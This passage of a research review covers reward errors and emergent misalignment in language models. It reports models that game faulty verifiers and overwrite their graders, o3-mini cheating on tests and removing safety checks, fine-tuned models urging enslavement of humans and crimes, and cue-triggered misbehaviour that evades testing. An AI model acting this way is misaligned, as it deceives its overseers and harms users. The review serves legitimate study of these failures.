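Rechecking labels is the most dependable remedy. It was the only one that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments, though it took two people for every database query. People don't have to recheck every label. In the main RLTHF experiment, human labels for the most doubtful 6% of the conversations helped raise agreement with human choices from 74.7% to 89.6%.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct the training signal instead. Rearranging the reward formula gives

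corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The correction makes individual rewards more variable, and this effect grows as J approaches zero. Developers have to apply the correction after comparing rewards within the group, because the comparison would otherwise cancel it.

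Such corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on wrong reference answers. Even with the true error rates supplied, it brought no consistent improvement, and for one large model it did worse than no correction. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these methods against errors that a model can exploit.

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it for one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier accepted everything the models wrote, so they could learn more only from the perfect one.

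Removing known triggers helps until the model finds another. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers had fine-tuned to resist phrases that made it accept wrong answers. The fine-tuning prevented all eight of the collapses that occurred with the original judge, but a fresh search found new phrases that made the improved judge accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

### Which models learned to seek the error?

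If a model reliably produces whatever triggers reward errors, those errors have changed its objective. This clearly happened to the models rewarded for "python", which learned to include the word and stopped doing the arithmetic they had been able to do. The models that answered within 10% of the correct value also learned to produce what the verifier rewarded, though this was much closer to the intended goal. Models trained with random errors developed no such habit and were only less accurate.

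Accidental faults in the reward can have the same effect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge wrongly rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematical problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. But some false positives stay harmless. When a set of programming tests passed some wrong programs, the model's reward rose by about eight points while its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model gained reward from the gaps in the tests without learning to target them.

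Whether such a habit carries over to other tasks is less certain. Egashira and colleagues tested their models only on sums, so the models may have learned "write python" only as a rule for arithmetic. Wu and Tang, also in the review, provide some evidence from inside a model. They trained a small model on programming tasks in which it could overwrite the program that graded it, and it came to do so in 99.9% of attempts. They found a pattern of activations that accompanied the cheating. Suppressing this pattern after training lowered the rate only to 72.3%, while using it during training to reduce the reward for suspicious answers lowered the rate to 24.9%. The pattern therefore contributes to the cheating but is far from the whole cause.

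Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. No study in the review trained agents on long tasks with a faulty verifier, although audits have found many weaknesses in the programs that grade such work. Larger models might find those weaknesses more easily, since a model can exploit an error only if its outputs sometimes trigger it.

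## Does fine-tuning on wrong answers change how a language model behaves elsewhere?

Fine-tuning a language model on wrong answers in one subject can make it give harmful answers in many others. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, narrower dataset. In most experiments that show this effect, researchers told another language model to write the wrong answers. Ordinary human mistakes have had much weaker effects so far.

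### Insecure code and harmful opinions

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can change how it answers questions unrelated to programming. A team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans first reported this effect in February 2025, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published an extended account in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But in response to questions unrelated to programming, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered violent advice.

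On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful conduct across many subjects after fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow subject. The 20% figure is probably too high for typical questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the team chose the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

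Three control experiments helped explain why fine-tuning on insecure code made a model volunteer harmful opinions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so programming data alone was not the cause. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it did not volunteer harmful opinions, whereas the insecure-code model did and usually still refused openly harmful requests. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. That model also seemed normal. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, because only in the original dataset does the assistant appear to be harming its user on purpose.

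Researchers found the effect even with training data that contained only numbers. They told a language model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the data. The sequences often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on these sequences gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

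### Wrong advice in other subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested whether ordinary bad advice would have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers also made secure and insecure answers to the original programming tasks.

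The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the responses. A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wanting more power was not enough on its own. The researchers replaced incoherent responses with new ones, and they read a sample of the worst responses from each model to check the grader.

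Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When a user needed cash quickly, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly due to the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the grader marked as incoherent rather than misaligned.

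Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't simply be the loss of safety training. Betley's team reached a similar conclusion with a model that had received no training as an assistant.

### Rewarding wrong answers

Fine-tuning shows the model the full text of each bad answer, so the model might pick up a malicious tone. Reinforcement learning removes this possibility, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a reward for each. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions,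 while models rewarded for accurate answers did not.

The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The later stages of training made the models less coherent, so the researchers measured each model at the last point where at most 5% of its answers were incoherent.

Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic reward error than a grader that rewards every bad answer. They trained o3-mini on programming tests with a grader that failed to detect cheating, and by the end of training the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it did become more deceptive in other tests. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and it was more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. These changes were less broad than those caused by training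 on bad advice.

### Ordinary human mistakes

The experiments most relevant to label noise in general use human-written data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 functions with security flaws from public software, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 faulty questions and answers on various subjects. For comparison, they used good human-written examples of each kind.

Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent. Among models with few incoherent answers, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset the models were trained on. Good human-written data also caused almost as much trouble as bad data. One model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user to put up a "no trespassing" sign to keep a neighbour off the lawn and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning.

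The cause was probably the writing's unfamiliar style rather than its mistakes. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the datasets, fine-tuning on them produced less incoherence and less misalignment. Still, these experiments are a weak test of the effects of human mistakes. Incoherence appeared after only five to ten training steps, so some of the coherent models may have seen too few mistakes to learn much from them. Wang and colleagues don't rule out true emergent misalignment from human-written data, especially if the data are more clearly malicious.

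### How reliably does the effect appear?

Schreiber and Goldstein's May 2026 study casts the most doubt on how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, in most cases twice. The fine-tuned models then completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, including one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

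Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both runs. Three more met it in one run. Larger models were generally more affected, with a correlation of 0.67, but that correlation is based on 13 models (including GPT-4o) and depends heavily on the few largest.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved the models at intervals during training and found that most of them learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. They conclude that training for too long causes the misalignment and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. GPT-4o's training service does not allow this, but cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 3% of its default removed about three quarters of the misalignment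 and kept 98% of the model's performance on the task.

The results were very different when they fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice.

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Models that became misaligned | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 12 of 12 |
| Average progress before misalignment appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Cases avoidable while keeping at least 90% of the task | 5 of 7 | None |

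The title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* therefore fits insecure code much better than medical advice. Part of the difference may come from the test, since many of the sentence openings concern harm and human safety, subjects close to the medical data. But this overlap can't explain all of the replications. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 questions from outside those subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

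Small models can also show the effect with suitable training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, another team found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in most smaller models, so failing to replicate the effect with it doesn't mean those models are immune.

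The case for early stopping is also less settled than the figures suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein call a version of a model safe if its scores do not differ significantly from those of the secure version, and a test with 720 answers could miss a small difference. Betley and colleagues also saw the coding skill appear before the misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the skill kept improving afterwards, and they doubt that simply stopping early would solve the problem.

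Differences in measurement make these studies hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that a misalignment rate depends on the questions, the grader and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Their test has 3,202 items on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad medical advice is not scored on medical questions. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment on other subjects. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the test questions did not cause it. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which harmful behaviours had increased.

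### Why one character could fit thousands of wrong answers

The leading explanation begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The text has many kinds of speakers, including careful doctors, sarcastic reviewers, internet trolls and fictional villains. Predictions are more accurate when they match the kind of person speaking, so the model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*. Later training makes a helpful assistant the usual persona, but the model can still imitate the others.

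Suppose a developer then fine-tunes the model on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about cars. The helpful assistant would rarely give such advice, so the training algorithm has to change the parameters to make bad advice more likely. It could adjust the model's answer to each question separately, but making the model more likely to write as a character who gives bad advice would improve its predictions on all 6,000 examples at once. In pretraining text, people who give dangerous advice about brakes may also recommend fraud or express contempt for others. The model starts doing the same, even though none of the 6,000 examples contained fraud or contempt.

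A simplified calculation shows how quickly wrong answers can favour such a character. If a model chose between two characters by Bayes' rule, then after n wrong answers

odds of the bad adviser = initial odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the bad adviser is than the helpful assistant to give each wrong answer. If the initial odds of the bad adviser are one in a million and the ratio is 10, the odds are even after six wrong answers and 1,000 to 1 in its favour after nine. By this rule, 6,000 examples would make the bad adviser practically certain, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions after training on that many.

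A character who gives bad advice only about cars would be just as consistent with the training data as one who gives bad advice in general. One possible reason the model doesn't learn the narrow character is that such characters are rare in pretraining text, which lowers their initial odds in the calculation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises evidence that the general solution is also more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data with a lower loss.

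### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each word or part of a word. They trained it on pretraining text, before any of the fine-tuning, and then searched for the relevant features in four steps:

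1. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original GPT-4o to see whether it would give misaligned answers.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether the harmful answers would stop.
4. They read the passages of text that activated each remaining feature most strongly.

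Ten features passed the first three steps. The most effective, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers kept incoherent answers to at most 10% in both cases, so the changes did not come from just making the model incoherent.

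The feature became more active in every misaligned model examined, and its activity perfectly separated those models from the ones trained on correct answers. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, which supports the view that their strange answers had a different cause.

The written reasoning of o3-mini also suggests a change of character. Before the researchers rewarded the model for wrong answers, its reasoning often contained statements that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes contained references to other personas, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces an answer.

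One evil character cannot be the whole explanation, however. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, even though the training data contained wrong facts. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Several of the other ten features also concerned sarcasm, and different datasets activated different combinations of features. The models seem to have learned a mixture of related styles, of which the toxic persona is the most malicious.

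### Falsehoods that the model can recognise

Harmless wrong answers can also cause misalignment, which gives another way to examine the persona explanation. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. When the training errors were mathematical, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the most extreme. The models lost little general ability. They repeated the kind of errors they had learned, but still assigned more probability to the true answer when given a choice.

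The researchers then changed a single fact at a time, using 12 recent news events. For each event, they generated two sets of training answers that asserted the same false outcome. One set came from a model simply told to assert it, and the other from a model given a detailed story in which it was true. They estimated from each trained model's activations how strongly it still represented the true outcome as true. Models that represented it more strongly were more misaligned. For the first set, the correlation was 0.96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. The second set caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 events.

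These results fit the persona explanation fairly well. A liar is a likely speaker of a statement the model represents as false, but an honest person could also have made the statement if the training data lead the model to represent it as true. However, persona features do not predict the size of the effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured eight traits, including dishonesty and manipulativeness, in the model's activations on each training set. The two versions of a false fact had similar scores, even though training on one caused more misalignment.

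Some researchers would prefer an explanation that doesn't rely on personas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating language models too much like people, and argues that the effect should follow from general principles of how models generalise from data. It examines whether the training examples and the harmful answers are already similar in the original model's internal representations. If they are, the spread from one to the other would be less surprising than it looks. This explanation is compatible with much of the evidence for personas, since a persona feature may just be one such similarity. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models, data and training methods, so no experiment has yet decided between them.

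### Reversing the change

Training on correct examples can quickly undo most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or roughly 120 to 140 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, all the harmful behaviours decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

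Rao, Gong and colleagues found in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) that a superficial difference in the data can make fine-tuning on good advice seem to reverse misalignment more fully than it does. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. In the second stage, just 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the third.

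The rapid recovery, which seemed to show that a little good data could protect a model permanently, largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. The safe answers had been much longer. With lengths matched, the risky advice could make the model misaligned again. This mainly undermined the evidence for a quick and lasting reversal, though the study is sometimes taken as evidence against emergent misalignment itself. The study covers only one model and does not directly contradict OpenAI's result, which involved a different model and different data. It does show that anyone measuring a reversal should check that the good and bad examples are otherwise alike.

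### A changed objective or a changed role?

The speed of OpenAI's reversal suggests that fine-tuning had changed the character the model usually plays rather than replaced its objective. About 120 pieces of secure code contain far too little information to teach a model how to treat people well, but they could be enough to return it to a helpful character it had never lost. Fine-tuning on good health advice also worked, which supports this view because the helpful character gives good answers about both code and health.

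Speed alone is weak evidence, though, because the misalignment is also easy to produce. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a very small set of added parameters produced it. If a small change to a model can create a harmful tendency, another small change may cancel it, whether the tendency is a role or an objective.

After the reversal, the model retrained on health advice had lost almost all of its broad harmful behaviour, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore reduce the broad behaviour more than the narrow habit, as we would expect if the original fine-tuning had taught the model a bad coding habit and also changed its character.

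Some of the broad misconduct can also survive later training and appear under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers like program code, the rate rose about tenfold to 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400. The later training had therefore removed nearly all of the effect even in this setting.

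Cues had a larger effect on one of the original controls, in which models were trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 had seemed normal after this training, but when Dubiński and colleagues put a similar remark about preparing a class around unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o hardly reacted to the same cue. The intent that the answers imply may therefore affect when a model misbehaves as well as whether it does.

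The clearest case of a role that depends on a cue involves training answers that were not wrong. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. They added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, even when a question had the distinctive format of those 90 examples. With it, they did so nearly every time. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character often had the same effect, so the models were responding more to the wording than to the meaning.

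Emergent misalignment gives mixed results on the three tests for a changed objective. It passes the transfer test because the harmful behaviour extends to subjects far from the training data. It also passes the intervention test in GPT-4o, where weakening one feature reduced the misalignment. The result of the direction test is less clear. The misaligned answers are coherent and lean towards harm, but a model with a settled aim of harming people would presumably pursue it in most conversations. Even on the selected questions, the original insecure-code model gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time, and it refused most openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

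A changed role therefore fits the evidence better than a changed objective. A changed role may be just as dangerous, because a model playing a malicious character may still give a user malicious advice. A role that depends on a cue is also harder to detect, since a developer who tests the model without the cue may find nothing wrong.

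## How much wrong data does it take, and which wrong data matter?

In experiments, the smallest share of wrong answers that had a visible effect on a language model's alignment ranges from about 1% to 75%. It depends on what the wrong answers look like, what good data accompany them and which questions the researchers ask the model afterwards. The choice of wrong answers can matter as much as their number, and adding good data sometimes hides misaligned behaviour instead of preventing it.

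### Mixing right and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" feature, also tested how much of a dataset has to be wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers, always 6,000 in total. The model began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions once 25% of its health advice data was subtly wrong. When the bad data was insecure code, the share had to reach 75%, and the misalignment was mild. They warn that 25% is not a lower limit, because deliberate attacks on training data have worked with much smaller shares.

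The persona feature was substantially more active when only 5% of the answers (300 out of 6,000) were wrong, although the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who monitored the feature could therefore get a warning that ordinary tests would not give. But the researchers picked this feature because it accompanies a kind of misconduct they already knew about, so it may give no warning of other kinds.

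A simplified calculation shows why thresholds can differ so much. Suppose, as before, that the model chooses between a helpful assistant and a bad adviser. Each wrong answer is r times as likely to come from the bad adviser, and each right answer is s times as likely to come from the assistant. If a share f of N answers is wrong, then

log-odds of the bad adviser = initial log-odds + N × [f log r − (1 − f) log s]

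With many examples, the sign of the bracket decides the outcome. The bad adviser wins if f is above

threshold = log s / (log r + log s)

The threshold is 23% if r is 10 and s is 2, and 75% if r is 2 and s is 8. Insecure code may have a high threshold because well-meaning programmers often write it, which keeps r small. Real models change more gradually than a single threshold implies, and the calculation doesn't explain why the persona feature rises at 5%.

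### Five ratios in four subjects

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, of which between 10% and 90% were wrong. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions on the same subject and checked its answers to unrelated questions for malice. These are the results for obviously wrong legal answers.

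| Wrong answers in training | Excellent legal answers | Dangerous legal answers | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No fine-tuning) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| 75% | 5% | 37% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0% | 87% | 29.7% |

The finance models followed a similar pattern, and the code models never gave a malicious answer. The published malice figures for health are identical to those for finance, presumably by mistake, so they add no evidence.

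Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of small amounts of wrong data. In the abstract, they write that making 10% to 25% of the data wrong dramatically degrades performance in the subject but not moral alignment. In the results, they call the effect of the same amounts on both insignificant. In the conclusion, they report a dramatic drop in both when just 10% of the data is wrong. Their tables show no malice at these levels and hardly any dangerous answers, but far fewer excellent answers in finance, health and law.

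Wrong data may not have caused that last drop. The point labelled "100% correct" in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, not a model fine-tuned on correct answers. The share of excellent finance answers fell from 89% at that point to 16% with 10% wrong data, but then barely changed, at 14% with 25% wrong data and 17% with 50%. If wrong answers were the cause, more of them should have done more harm. Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause, perhaps because the models copied the style of training answers that were correct but plainer than GPT-4o's own.

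The two studies also found misconduct starting at different proportions of wrong data. Malice appeared only at 75% in Ouyang's models, while OpenAI's health models became misaligned at 25%. Differences in the questions, the graders and the definitions of misconduct may all have contributed. Ouyang and colleagues also set their models to give only their most likely answer, so they could have missed behaviour that would otherwise appear in one answer out of ten.

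Training on mostly wrong answers did not always ruin the model's performance in the subject. When 75% of the legal training answers were subtly wrong, only 9% of the model's legal answers were dangerous, but when 90% were wrong, 76% were dangerous. The low figure at 75% may be because there are many ways to get a legal question wrong, so the right answer can remain the most likely one even when most training answers are wrong, as with label errors spread over many classes. GPT-4o also starts with a good deal of correct legal knowledge, which 6,000 examples may not override.

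### Separating wrong data from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can do harm even when the data are good. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) makes a more general claim in its title and reports before-and-after differences that were consistent across four models and three tasks. To measure the effect of wrong answers, researchers therefore need a control model fine-tuned only on good ones.

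Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed bad medical advice into a standard collection of instructions and fine-tuned two small models on the result. They tested whether each model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, for instance by calling a product healthy after identifying a harmful substance in it. With 1% bad advice, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell 25% below that of the original model and more than 30% below that of the control. The good data alone had made the model slightly more honest, so they can't explain the drop. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8% with the same proportion of bad advice.

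A second test, which checked whether a model's final answer contradicted its written reasoning, gave less consistent results. Qwen's deception rate was 18.9% in the control, 22.8% with 2% bad advice and 26.3% with 20%. The test has about 180 scenarios, so the 2% dose added only about seven deceptive answers. Llama's rate was 25.7% in the control, 21.1% with 5% bad advice, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, which looks more like chance than a response to the dose. Neither model lost general ability in mathematics or programming, so testing only those skills would not have revealed a problem.

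*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that a 1% to 5% share of bad samples is enough to cause substantial dishonesty, and that lowering that share from 50% helps only slightly. Both works come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so this is not independent confirmation.

Hu and colleagues also tested a source of bad data that doesn't involve deliberate sabotage. They simulated an AI therapist that trains on the conversations its users rate most highly. Some simulated users were biased, such as a man with a history of alcoholism who wants encouragement to drink. The trained model's deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20% and 36.5% when all users were biased. They emphasise the rise at 10%, but the rate was lower at 20%, so that rise may be due to chance, and the trend is convincing only at higher shares.

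### Why some wrong answers matter more

Two sets of equally wrong answers can have very different effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines which examples in OpenAI's datasets cause the misalignment. It uses the bad advice on careers, cars and education, and mostly studies OLMo 3 7B, an open model.

Their method estimates how a training step on one example would change the model's conduct. The gradient of a quantity is the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of an example's loss, so for a small step

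change in misalignment ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of misalignment · gradient of the example's loss)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. An example has a high influence score if learning it pushes the parameters in a direction that also makes misaligned answers more likely. The researchers used refined versions of this score and tested them by retraining the model on selected examples, 12 times for each selection.

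After training on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, OLMo gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The contrast was greater when the researchers trained on only 5% of the data, with one selection producing a rate of up to 60% and another only 20%.

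Even a random 5%, or about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no misalignment after training on 300 wrong answers mixed with 5,700 right ones. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the right answers in a mixture limit the misalignment. Neither the number of wrong answers nor their share is enough to predict the result.

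Paulo and colleagues could only partly explain why some examples matter more. Influential examples were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence. An example's length was a poor guide to its influence. Part of the difference is that models learn the narrow habit, giving bad advice in the training subject, better from some examples. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave such advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set.

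Recognising bad advice is also different from recognising the advice that influences the model. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, a standard safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), while influence scores separated them less accurately (0.917). Yet filtering by influence score was at least as effective at changing the model's behaviour as filtering with the classifier.

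The most influential examples also vary from model to model. For car advice, influence scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 between most pairs of models, but for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Scores from separate training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore can't rely on another model's scores to find the worst examples.

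### Can a developer predict the damage from the data?

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict misalignment before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets, 32 in all, and used multiple-choice questions to look for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They counted a failure only if it increased by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain, a control that Ouyang's study lacked.

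The forecaster uses one language model to inspect the dataset and another to score its "coherence", meaning how far the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional rather than random or incompetent. A simple formula combines these scores with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model already was to it. The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models than those used to fit the formula. Leading language models that made the prediction directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

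A dataset's highest coherence score for any failure carried the most weight in the formula and had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that training on the dataset caused. This fits the idea that models pick up a consistent character more readily than scattered mistakes, but none of the 32 datasets consisted of random errors. Ten contained deliberately bad answers, six contained verified good ones, and the other 16 came from two ordinary collections, most with deliberately bad answers mixed in. The score may therefore just distinguish bad data from good. The instructions to the rating model also presented coherence as an established cause of misalignment, so the study mostly assumed that coherence matters rather than testing it.

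Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter ordinary training data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and removed those that a classifier flagged with the forecaster's help. Models trained on the rest generally showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full set. But the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of conversations at random, and the benefit in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 was within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that ordinary data contain examples that make a model behave worse.

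### When good data hide the misconduct

Diluting bad data with good data can make a model look safe in general tests while it still misbehaves in particular settings. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the models the usual eight questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like program code.

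| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with the coding cue | GPT-4.1, with the coding cue | Either model, without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% | At most about 2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% | At most about 2% |

Without the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture, even when conversations made up only a tenth of the data. With the cue, some misalignment appeared when 5% of the data was insecure code. The apparent threshold therefore depends on the test questions. OpenAI's figure of 75% for code came from questions without a cue, so misalignment that depends on one could have started at a lower percentage.

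In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues put a poisonous ingredient in every fish recipe and left the other recipes harmless. After training on a set with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user felt bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Neither question asks for a recipe, so the model had learned more than a rule about ingredients.

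The mathematics of noisy labels helps explain this. Only 20% of the recipes were poisonous, but every fish recipe was. Adding harmless meat recipes lowers the overall share of bad examples, but the most common kind of answer about fish is still a poisonous one. A helpful assistant fits the meat recipes and a poisoner fits the fish recipes, but a character who is malicious only when asked about fish fits the whole dataset. Training on the diluted data therefore favours that conditional character.

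More bad data doesn't always produce more misaligned answers, even with the cue. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a wish, its misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code rose beyond a certain point. Repeated training runs confirmed that this decline was not due to chance. An average over several questions can hide such reversals.

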